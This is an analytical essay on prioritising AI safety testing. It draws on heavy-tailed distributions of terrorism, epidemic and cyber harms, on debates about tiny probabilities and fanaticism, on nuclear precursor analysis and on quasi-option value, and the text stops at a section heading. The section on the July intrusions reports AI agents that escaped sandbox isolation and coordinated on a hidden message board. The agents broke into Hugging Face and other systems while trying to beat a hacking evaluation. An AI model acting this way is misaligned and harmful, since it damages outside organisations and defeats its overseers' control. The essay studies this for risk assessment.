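### Terrorist attacks, epidemics and cyber incidents

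Clauset and colleagues studied a database of terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to June 2006, which includes 9,101 deadly attacks with an average of 4.35 deaths. They fitted a power law to the 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths. Their published exponent of 2.38 describes the chance of exactly a given number of deaths. It is one higher than the α used here, which is therefore about 1.38. At that value, the worst 1% of attacks in the tail cause about 28% of the tail's deaths. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001, with 2,749 deaths, accounts for about 7% of all the deaths in the database. Clauset and colleagues argue that it was not an outlier, because it lies on the same curve as the smaller attacks. They also tested and rejected a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of severity follows a bell curve.

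The evidence for epidemics is more disputed. Cirillo and Taleb estimate α at about 0.62 for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths. Taken literally, that implies an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive. They therefore capped deaths at the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion. With that cap, they estimate that epidemics above the threshold kill 20.1 million people on average, and that the 2,500-year historical record, with its average of 13.9 million, understates the toll.

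The exponent is uncertain because only about 25 epidemics lie above the threshold. The range within two standard errors of the estimate runs from about α = 0.4 to α = 1.7. Cirillo and Taleb found that α stays below 1 when they vary each death toll at random by up to 20%, but this only tests the effect of errors in the tolls and does not make up for the small number of epidemics.

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same list and found that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite average, fits it equally well. He also notes that the list contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, and attributes this mainly to missing records. These are good reasons to doubt the exact exponent, but the choice of distribution matters less for how concentrated the harm is. Under Corral's fitted log-normal, with deaths capped at the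 world's population, the worst 1% of epidemics would still cause roughly three-quarters of all deaths.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, avoid the cap by measuring intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population. They compiled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of them with known death tolls, and found a tail with α of about 0.71. The shape of the tail seemed stable over the centuries, while the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. An epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was expected once every 91 years at the time, but is expected only about once every 400 years today, because new epidemics have been less frequent. Marani and colleagues warn that environmental change could triple the rate at which diseases emerge, which would shorten the interval to about 127 years. A developer who uses the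 shape of this tail to estimate severity must therefore still estimate separately how often events occur.

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) measured data breaches by the number of people whose personal data were lost. It found an α of 0.7 ± 0.1 for organisations of different types and sizes. With α below 1, total losses grow faster than time. Doubling the period multiplies losses by about 2.7, because a longer period is more likely to include a breach larger than any before it.

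Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to search cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events that hit several organisations at once, and found more than 150. They measured an event's size by the number of organisations that claimed, adjusted for the number of claims available each year. Their power law has an α of about 0.74. They estimate that an event the size of MOVEit, the largest in their data, occurs about every four years, and one a hundred times larger about every 206 years. They take MOVEit to have cost $2 billion, which puts the larger event at $200 billion. The 206-year estimate has a standard deviation of 621 years, so it is reliable to little more than an order of magnitude. A log-normal fitted slightly but not significantly better than the power law, which they kept because they wanted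 a worst case.

| Measure of severity | Source | α | How much rarer an event ten times as large is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per terrorist attack | Clauset and colleagues | 1.38 | 24 times |
| Deaths per epidemic | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.62 | 4 times |
| Yearly deaths in an epidemic, as a share of world population | Marani and colleagues | 0.71 | 5 times |
| Personal records lost per data breach | Maillart and Sornette | 0.7 | 5 times |
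| Organisations hit per cyber event | Henderson and colleagues | 0.74 | 5.5 times |

Neither cyber exponent describes financial losses. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls as breaches get larger, so dollar losses may have a lighter tail than the number of records breached.

### What is known about AI incidents

Nobody appears to have published a fitted severity distribution for AI incidents. *RiskNet* (2026) comes closest. It groups news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and fits a power law, with an exponent of 2.53, to the number of reports per incident. That number measures press coverage, and an embarrassing chatbot reply can easily get more coverage than a fatal incident.

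The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the severity of incidents. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses its ratings of 1,498 incidents across ten kinds of harm, but treats them as ranks. Estimating a tail requires the number of deaths or dollars lost, which ranks don't provide.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) weights incidents involving self-driving vehicles by severity. About 96% were negligible or minor, and only three reached the "substantial" level. The number of incidents had levelled off while the severity-weighted total seemed to be rising, although the evidence for the rise was marginal (p = 0.078). Three incidents are too few to estimate the shape of the distribution's tail, but enough to make a trend in severity differ from a trend in counts.

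Counts of AI incidents are also unreliable. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that the two best-known public databases define incidents differently and that AI harms are systematically under-reported. Any exponent for AI-assisted catastrophes therefore has to come from another field.

### From heavy tails to testing priorities

The argument that heavy tails justify concentrating on catastrophic harms has three premises:

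1. Catastrophic harm categories have heavy tails, so a few events cause most of their harm.
2. Everyday categories have thin tails, so their total harm is roughly the number of cases times a stable average.
3. A few years of incident records contain many everyday cases but usually none of the largest events.

If all three are true, incident counts understate the harm of catastrophic categories relative to everyday ones. The argument doesn't show how large the error is. A heavy-tailed category can still cause less harm than a common, thin-tailed one. Terrorism has a heavy tail, but the attacks in the database killed about 39,600 people in 38 years, or roughly a thousand a year worldwide.

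The third premise is the safest, because it follows from the arithmetic of short records. But small events can provide information about large ones. Seismologists use small earthquakes to estimate how often large ones occur, and *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) suggests that common terrorist attacks can similarly provide information about extremely rare ones. A developer that recorded the size of each incident as well as the number could do this for cybercrime, where small incidents are plentiful, but not for AI-assisted pandemics, which have no small cases.

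### How far the tail extends

Harm has an upper limit even in catastrophic categories with heavy tails. No pandemic can kill more than about eight billion people, so expected deaths are always finite. The tail can still account for most of them. Suppose pandemic deaths follow a power law with α = 0.7 that starts at 1,000 deaths and stops at eight billion. Roughly 70% of the expected deaths then come from pandemics worse than the Black Death, the largest on record, so most of the estimate depends on a range of severity in which no pandemic has been observed. Pandemics that kill more than 800 million people account for half of the expected deaths.

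Tails can also end well before they reach the size of the population, because people react. Henderson and colleagues mention NotPetya, destructive malware that spread between companies. As news of it got out, unaffected companies switched off their computers by hand. Reactions like this would make very large events rarer than a power law fitted to smaller ones predicts.

Borrowing an exponent from another field is riskier still. According to *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009), researchers had proposed two explanations for the power law in terrorism. In one, states and terrorists compete over which planned attacks succeed, and larger plans are less likely to succeed. In the other, terrorist cells merge and break up until their sizes follow a power law, and the severity of an attack depends on the size of the cell. Knowledge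 of the underlying processes is very limited, according to the paper. If severity does depend on group size, an AI model that lets three people do the work of thirty could change the exponent, and we could not estimate by how much from decades of data on bombings.

Historical epidemics are an uncertain guide for similar reasons. Marani and colleagues left out every epidemic that vaccines or effective treatments ended, so their tail describes diseases that spread without modern medicine. An engineered pathogen might spread faster than the natural ones in their data, or a vaccine against it might be available within a year.

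The way a harm grows may be a better guide to whether it is heavy-tailed than a borrowed number. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that the growth rate of an epidemic can have a thin tail while the death toll has a heavy one. Growth compounds, so a modest difference in the rate becomes an enormous difference in the outcome. There is therefore reason to expect heavy tails from harms that reproduce themselves, such as contagious pathogens and self-spreading malware. This argument does not apply to chemical attacks, which could be terrible but do not reproduce themselves. That gives developers some reason to treat biological and chemical weapons differently, as OpenAI does when it prioritises biological evaluations.

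### Everyday harms with a common cause

Cirillo and Taleb contrast pandemics with car accidents, heart attacks and falls from ladders, whose totals have thin tails. One fall does not cause another, so the total changes little from year to year, and last year's count is a good forecast of this year's. Many everyday harms from chatbots look similar. A teenager may die after a conversation about suicide goes wrong, but that conversation does not normally cause many others to go wrong.

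This premise is weaker for money than for deaths. For example, the copyright awards that Yu and colleagues used ranged from hundreds of dollars to millions. Fraud losses could plausibly vary as widely, although fraud is a common crime with mostly small victims.

A more serious problem is that the cases may share a cause, because a billion people may use the same model. Suppose each of them has a one-in-a-million chance per year of serious harm from a bad answer. If the cases are independent, there will be about 1,000 a year, and nearly always between 930 and 1,070. Now suppose the risk is half as high in 99 years out of 100, but in the remaining year a faulty update raises it to 50.5 in a million. A normal year then has about 500 cases and the bad year about 50,500. The long-run average is still 1,000 a year, but about half of all the harm occurs in one year out of a hundred. A developer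 with five years of records has a 95% chance of having seen only normal years, in which case it would estimate the average at about half its true value.

These figures are invented, and there is little direct evidence on how often AI faults harm many users at once. Cyber insurers have more experience with the problem. They separate one-off losses, which they can absorb fairly easily, from losses that many clients suffer for the same reason. Henderson and colleagues found that all four events in their data with losses of around $1 billion or more were among the ten with the most victims. One was the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update, not an attack, disrupted a large number of companies that had installed the same security product.

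If AI products can fail in this way, an everyday category can also have a heavy tail, and its incident count can mislead in the same direction as the count for a catastrophic category. It would also be unclear whether 50,000 injuries from one update count as a single incident under OpenAI's governance document. A shared fault should be easier to catch in testing, though, because it should also appear in the tester's copy. A routine test before each update therefore has a reasonable chance of finding it, if the test covers the right kind of conversation.

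### When the tail should dominate a decision

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman makes an influential argument that rare disasters can dominate a decision. He asks how much consumption a society should give up now to secure an extra unit of consumption in an uncertain future. An extra unit is worth more to people the poorer they are, and he assumes that its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

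The society must also use a limited number of observations to estimate how variable the future is. Even if the growth of consumption follows a bell curve, uncertainty about the width of the curve gives the forecast a power-law tail. As outcomes get worse, their probability falls like a power law, but the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially. The rise eventually outpaces the fall, so the expected value of the extra unit is infinite. Weitzman calls this the "dismal theorem". It holds for any finite number of observations, because they always leave some uncertainty about the worst outcomes.

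Weitzman avoids the conclusion that society should pay an infinite price by putting a floor under consumption, tied to the value that people place on survival. The result is then finite but very sensitive to the floor. If society values survival at 1,000 times consumption per head, he calculates that it would give up about 83% of its consumption to remove a 1-in-200 chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. At 100 times, roughly the conventional figure for one person's life, the same formula gives 33%. Observations of ordinary years cannot determine which figure is right.

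The theorem applies only where losses have no known limit. If a risk affects only a small part of what a society has, the tail matters much less. Weitzman thinks asteroids are less worrying than climate change because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have struck. He lists pandemics, biotechnology and "runaway computer systems" among the other risks the theorem might apply to, and says we have to judge each case separately. In a later exchange, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than the particulars.

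William Nordhaus, another climate economist, concludes in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are much narrower than Weitzman suggests and do not hold for a wide range of uncertain scenarios. He especially criticizes the assumption that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) points out that a society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a collision. Real societies accept some tiny risks when removing them is ruinously expensive.

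Nordhaus also shows that, in his simplified version, a heavy tail gives an infinite result only if it is heavy enough relative to the degree of risk aversion. He examined falls in economic output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found exponents of around 4 for most of his samples and about 2.4 for the worst declines. With an exponent of 3, the coefficient of risk aversion would have to be at least 4 for an infinite result, whereas Weitzman considers 2 plausible. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but it only partly addresses Weitzman's concern about disasters outside the historical record.

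Nordhaus proposes testing how much a tail matters by extending the analysis to rarer and rarer events and seeing how the best policy changes. His example is a rule on how far from an earthquake fault people may build. If planning for the 1,000-year earthquake instead of the 100-year one hardly changes the distance, the tail is irrelevant. If the distance increases but eventually settles, the tail matters but ordinary analysis still works, which Nordhaus calls "weak tail dominance". If the distance keeps increasing without end, there is no best policy, as in the dismal theorem. Pandemic deaths cannot exceed the population, so this last case cannot arise as long as every death counts equally, and a developer comparing expected deaths would face weak tail dominance at most.

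Nordhaus's most useful objection to the dismal theorem, for dividing a testing budget, is that the theorem contains no policy choice. A tail can dominate the expected loss without affecting the decision. If the worst asteroids would destroy the Earth whatever anyone did, they should not influence spending on asteroid defence, even though they account for most of the expected deaths. Similarly, a heavy tail in pandemic deaths is a reason for biological evaluations only to the extent that the results could prevent some of the largest pandemics. If those would come mainly from nature, or from state laboratories that don't need a chatbot, a developer would have little reason to move its next month of testing away from self-harm, even if the tail were as heavy as Cirillo and Taleb estimate.

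## How far estimates of very small probabilities can be trusted

The invented comparison between suicides linked to a chatbot and a pandemic gave the pandemic a 1 in 50,000 chance each year, which made the expected toll of each harm 40 deaths a year. At 1 in 5,000, the pandemic's expected toll would be 400 deaths a year, and at 1 in 500,000 it would be 4. A developer can't use past cases to work out which of these chances is right, because there aren't any. So the developer has to ask how reliable the probability is before multiplying. Better evidence can improve an unreliable estimate, but philosophers also disagree about whether a tiny chance of a vast loss should govern a decision at all, even when everyone accepts the probability.

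### When the argument itself may be wrong

An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe has assumed that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this assumption can matter. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the expert's argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. The expert's figure is P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Someone still has to estimate how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely the catastrophe would be in that case.

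Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed. If it is flawed, the reader puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand. Multiplying these two chances gives one in a million, so the reader's overall estimate is about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that estimate comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

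A one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Flaws can lie in the calculation, in the model or in the theory behind the model. For example, the designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

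Particle colliders are a purer case, because physicists calculated the chance that one would destroy the Earth. A 1999 analysis found a chance below two in a billion per year that an American collider, the RHIC, would create a form of matter that converts the whole planet into more of itself. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimate itself. Two other researchers noticed a gap in the analysis only after the collider had run for five years. The analysis relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. Their corrected figure was even lower, at less than one in a trillion, so the gap turned out to be harmless.

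*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the odds of a disaster caused by black holes from the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument about the physical world is reliable enough to support a number like that, so it can only reflect confidence in the physics.

A very low risk estimate gains more credibility from additional independent arguments than from a smaller number. The main safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva first argued that they would decay immediately. If that were wrong, they would still be unlikely to lose their electric charge, which a black hole would have to do to be dangerous. If that were wrong too, the survival of certain dense stars would limit how fast a black hole could grow. Each later argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. Ord and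 colleagues praise this approach but wanted more work on the chance that the whole analysis was flawed.

Doubt about an argument could lower most risk estimates as easily as raise them, but an estimate that is already close to zero has hardly any room to fall. A small chance of error makes little difference to an estimate of 10%.

In AI testing, the formula therefore applies mostly to claims of safety. A developer may conclude that a model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, or that agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) cannot escape a sealed test environment. If the conclusion is right, the risk is close to zero, so the remaining risk comes from the chance that the tests missed an ability or that the environment was not fully sealed. A developer who reports a very low risk should say how likely its evaluation is to be wrong. A second check that could fail only for different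 reasons may be more useful than repeating the first.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Suppose nobody disputes the probability. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which the essayist Gwern retells, a mugger asks his victim how likely he is to honour a deal, and the victim answers one in a quadrillion. If the mugger wants $10, any promise worth more than $10 quadrillion gives the deal a positive expected value, so a victim who maximises expected value hands over the money. Bostrom called this "Pascal's mugging", after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness makes it worth believing in God. The equivalent in AI safety testing would be a stranger who claims that a model will end the world unless a developer spends its whole testing budget on his favourite test.

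Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean the view that a large enough prize can always make up for a low probability. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any modest value v, there is a larger value V such that a probability ε of V is better than v for certain. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) states the counterpart for harm, which is that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse. A fanatic in this sense would allow any number of certain deaths from everyday harms to avoid a one-in-a-googol chance of something sufficiently terrible.

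Bradley Monton rejects this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Besides the mugging, he uses the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. In the version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the player has a three-in-four chance of winning $4 or less, but the expected prize is infinite. Someone who maximises expected winnings should therefore pay any price to play, and will almost certainly end up poor.

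Monton also argues from mortality. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of similar choices, because good and bad luck average out. But nobody lives long enough to be likely to win a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble, so a person who keeps taking such gambles will almost certainly lose every time.

Wilkinson finds this argument fairly persuasive when only the gambler's own life is at stake. But he says moral decisions are different because countless people make them, so the rare successes do occur. This reply fits AI developers less well, because a handful of companies make the most important choices and a bad enough outcome would end the series of decisions before their results could average out.

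His case for fanaticism includes an argument that he credits to Nicholas Beckstead. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems clearly better than saving one life for certain. We can repeat this kind of trade, each time giving up another millionth of the remaining chance for a vastly larger number of lives. After about 21 million trades, the chance of saving anybody is below one in a billion, yet every trade looked like an improvement. If each option is better than the one before it, the last must be better than the first.

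Someone can avoid fanaticism by holding that, at some point, no number of extra lives makes up for losing a millionth of the chance. Wilkinson admits that this may be a minor drawback. He thinks rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences, for example that the right choice today can depend on events in ancient Egypt that the choice cannot affect. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also concludes that nobody can satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in every case.

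For a testing budget, the more pressing difficulty is how to apply Monton's rule. In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some enormous N. The game is obviously worth playing, but each possible result is so improbable that the rule would set its probability to zero, giving the game no value. Pruss is sympathetic to the rule, so he proposes an amendment.

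Small risks also add up when they are repeated. "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian", an essay on an effective altruism forum, estimates that crossing a British road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of injury. Someone who did this every day for sixty years would have roughly a 16% chance of being injured. Similarly, if each query to a chatbot had a one-in-a-trillion chance of contributing to a disaster, a trillion queries a year would lead to about one disaster a year. Anyone who wants to ignore probabilities below some threshold has to apply that threshold to a product's whole period of use, or the answer will depend on how finely the risk is divided.

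### Whether AI catastrophe is improbable enough

Most people who worry about AI catastrophe think it is far more likely than one in a quadrillion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded. It concludes that Pascal's mugging is not really relevant, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. It accepts that these probabilities come from expert judgement and not from repeated trials, but points out that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials either, and managers still had to choose whether to launch.

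In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) writes that he would not object to releasing a model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. At one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths in a population of eight billion. He takes that figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because doing so would come too close to Pascal's wager. He estimates that the actual risk from AI is in double-digit percentages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction in return for the benefits of AI. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately, because at 2% per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

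If the risk is anywhere near these levels, or near the Delphi panel's estimates, the dispute over fanaticism hardly matters, because Monton's rule concerns much smaller probabilities. The estimates could be far too high, but even if the true chance of extinction were 0.1%, a hundredth of a 10% estimate, the expected toll would still be eight million deaths.

These percentages describe the risk from AI as a whole, over years and across all developers, but a developer has to decide about one month of testing. Suppose the overall chance of a disaster that kills a billion people is 5%, and an extra month of biological evaluations removes one part in 100,000 of that risk. The month then lowers the chance by one in two million and saves 500 lives in expectation. One in two million is about a sixteenth of the risk of crossing a road once without looking, and people routinely design safety rules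 around odds like that. If the month removed only one part in a trillion, the decision would start to resemble Pascal's mugging. The largest uncertainty is how much the testing reduces the risk, which neither Monton nor Wilkinson can help estimate.

### Asking for a causal pathway instead of a number

OpenAI's "plausible" criterion avoids much of this trouble because it requires a causal pathway, not a probability. OpenAI judges plausibility through what it calls a holistic assessment, drawing on its own research, outside specialists and governments. It considers likelihood later, when it judges whether its safeguards are good enough. A footnote adds that harms that have never occurred may still need significant safeguards, so the absence of past cases does not remove a category from the list.

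This filter handles the mugger quite well, because he offers a huge number and no mechanism. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Without a plausible mechanism, the world seems just as likely to end if nobody drops it, so the two risks cancel out. By contrast, someone who says a novice could use a chatbot to make a known pathogen can name the steps, and testers can check whether a model helps with each.

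But the criterion admits some very unlikely harms. A pathway with ten steps, each with a 10% chance given the ones before it, has a one in ten billion chance of being completed, yet it would still count as identifiable. People often find a story more convincing when it has more detail, even though the detail makes it less probable, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. A harm that meets the criterion therefore deserves a closer look, but perhaps not much of the budget.

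The criterion also excludes harms whose mechanism nobody has worked out. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, for example, could not have described a pathway through lithium-7 before the test. OpenAI partly covers this gap with its Research Categories, some of which it includes because their threat models are still immature. Harms that build up from many small influences, such as a gradual loss of trust in news, are also hard to describe as a pathway to one severe outcome.

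Persuasion seems to pass this filter as easily as the teenager's conversation does, yet OpenAI dropped it from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary on the change, finds only one technical reason for it in the framework, which is that a harm must be instantaneous or irremediable.

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI warned that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act for long periods without direction might get around the sandboxes and monitoring that constrain it, which could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. Something fairly close to this happened fifteen months later.

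### How near misses inform an estimate

Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate how often very rare accidents happen. Reactor cores melt too rarely for engineers to learn much about a particular type of plant by counting meltdowns, but pumps fail and valves stick quite often. In precursor analysis, engineers study these smaller events and assess how close each one came to a meltdown. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme of this kind since 1979.

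An analyst starts with something that really happened, such as a backup generator that failed to start. The analyst places it in an event tree, a diagram of everything that would have to go wrong between that failure and damage to the core. The barriers that were still working each have a known failure rate, so the analyst can calculate the chance that they would all have failed too. If that chance is at least one in a million, the Commission counts the event as a precursor. A rough estimate of the accident rate is then

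accidents per reactor-year ≈ (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / reactor-years observed

where each c is the chance that one of the n events would have gone on to damage the core. Suppose a group of reactors runs for 1,000 reactor-years without a meltdown but has three precursors, with chances of 1 in 100, 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,000. These add up to 0.013, which gives about one meltdown in 77,000 reactor-years. A simple count of meltdowns would have given zero.

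Ord and colleagues also recommend that when the method behind an estimate predicts smaller, more common disasters too, people compare those predictions with what happens. A method that predicts one small escape in a century should lose credibility if three happen in a year.

People can also misread a near miss as good news. Before the *Challenger* accident, which began with a failed booster seal, engineers had found damaged seals after several shuttle flights that landed safely. Some managers took the safe landings as a sign that the shuttle could tolerate the damage.

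### What the July intrusions add

The break-in at Hugging Face that helped prompt OpenAI to revise its framework happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents also entered a Modal Labs customer's environment and a user's account on another, unnamed service.

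METR, a research institute that reviewed the incident, found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that they were trying to work out how to get past a common hacking evaluation.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour that led to the breach emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios reports that the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. A precursor programme would have recorded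 that alert as an event and checked which barriers remained between those agents and the internet.

The attack is strong evidence against arguments that such an event was very unlikely. Before July, a developer could have argued that agents in an isolated test were very unlikely to break into another company. If someone had put the chance at one in a million, it would now be more sensible to conclude that the argument was flawed than that a one-in-a-million event had occurred. The pathway in OpenAI's framework was previously only plausible, and it has now been partly observed, at least as far as the intrusion.

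Turning the attack into a rate is much harder, because that requires knowing how many comparable evaluations developers have run, and there seems to be no public count. The 700 agents do not count as 700 independent near misses, because they worked on the same problem and shared information. The three outside intrusions may have a common cause too. The models also had fewer safeguards than released ones, so the attack is a poor guide to how often a public product would do the same.

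How severe the consequences could have been is even less certain. The agents were trying to beat a test, and nothing in these accounts suggests losses near the $1 billion in OpenAI's lower threshold. To treat the attack as a precursor, an analyst would need to know the chance that such an intrusion leads to a catastrophe. If intrusions like this occur once a year and one in 100 causes a billion-dollar loss, such a loss would occur about once a century on average, but if only one in 100,000 does, it would occur about once every 100,000 years. An analyst could not tell from the July attack which figure is closer to the truth.

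A nuclear analyst could narrow the range with an event tree and decades of data on pumps and valves. For AI agents, an analyst would first have to find out what the intruding agents could reach from inside Hugging Face, whether they could have spread to the many organisations that download models from it, and how quickly people could have cut them off. The estimate also depends on the agents' aims, a factor that doesn't arise with pumps and valves. A developer could investigate much of this by staging break-ins on copies of real systems, which would arguably be a better use of an extra month than measuring again whether agents can break in.

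The attack is a good reason to raise estimates for cyberattacks by AI agents and for loss of control over them, and to check more thoroughly that test environments are isolated. But it provides almost no information about whether a chatbot could help a novice make a pathogen, so the 1 in 50,000 in the invented comparison is as uncertain as before.

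## Irreversible harm and the chance to learn from mistakes

An irreversible harm is one that nobody can undo or halt once it has begun, and OpenAI's fifth criterion partly concerns such harms. After the July intrusions, OpenAI could still learn from its mistake and tighten its monitoring. But if a developer underestimates the risk of a pandemic, changing its practice after the first outbreak will not stop the disease. Irreversibility can be a reason to test before release even when frequency and severity alone would favour releasing at once, but this depends on what is irreversible.

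### Victims, societies and developers

Some harms are irreversible for the victim. Nobody can bring back a teenager who has died after a conversation about suicide, or make strangers forget an intimate photograph they have seen. But these harms usually occur in separate cases, so a developer that fixes or withdraws the model can still prevent later ones.

Other harms are irreversible for a society. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, blocking the model afterwards does not slow the disease, which spreads from person to person. An institution such as an independent court can take decades to rebuild, even if the software that helped to undermine it is blocked.

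A developer also takes an irreversible step when it publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. While the weights stay on its own computers, the developer can change the model or switch it off for everybody. Once it publishes them, people can keep copies and remove the model's refusals, and the developer can't correct those copies.

When to test for a harm depends on whether withdrawing the model would stop it. Withdrawal would not stop an epidemic, so the developer has to find the problem before the first case. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw it afterwards, so it has to find even everyday harms before publication. This applies most strongly to deliberate misuse, because well-meaning users will mostly move to a corrected version while fraudsters keep the old one. A harm that is permanent only for its victim is more severe for that reason,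 but the severity figure should already include that.

### The value of waiting to learn

Economists studying threats to nature worked out how irreversibility affects a decision. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) introduced what is now called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only if the decision-maker is uncertain and has an opportunity to learn more. In Arrow and Fisher's example, the authorities can either preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. If they preserve it, they can still choose logging later, when they know more, but if they log it they cannot get the forest back.

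Suppose a developer is planning for the next two years. A released model brings 10 units of benefit a year, but there is a 10% chance that it contains a fault that causes 60 units of harm each year it is in use. By the end of the first year, the developer knows whether the fault exists, either from use or, if it has waited to release the model, from tests. If it still has the choice, it then releases the model or keeps it in use only if there is no fault.

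| Choice | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, with the option to withdraw | 10 − 6 = 4 | 90% × 10 = 9 | 13 |
| Release, with no way to withdraw | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 8 |
| Wait and test | 0 | 90% × 10 = 9 | 9 |

The developer should release now if it can withdraw the model, because 13 is more than 9, and wait if it cannot, because 8 is less than 9. The chance of the fault and the harm it does each year are the same in both cases, so the two would look identical in a table of expected harm per year.

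A developer that ignored the possibility of learning would get this wrong. It would value waiting at only 4, the expected gain from releasing in the second year without knowing any more, and would choose the irreversible release worth 8. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, define the missing amount as

quasi-option value = V̂(0) − V*(0) = 9 − 4 = 5

where V̂(0) is the value of waiting if the developer will learn about the fault in time, and V*(0) is its value if the developer will not. The 5 is also the 10% chance of a fault multiplied by the net loss of 50 that learning prevents. Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a shadow tax on going ahead. Subtracting it from 8 leaves 3, which is less than 4, so even a developer that had ignored learning would now wait.

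The tax doesn't always change the decision. With a 5% chance of a fault, an irreversible release would be worth 14 and waiting only 9.5. Waiting becomes the better choice when the chance of a fault exceeds one in eleven, compared with one in six if the developer can withdraw the model. If the model would stay in use for ten years and testing still took one, the threshold for an irreversible release would fall to about one in fifty. Long-lasting harms therefore justify waiting at much lower probabilities. The effect can disappear in more general models. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people strongly resist shifting consumption between periods.

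The example also assumes that the tests always find the fault. If they found it only four times in five, waiting would be worth 8, the same as an irreversible release.

### When only use can teach

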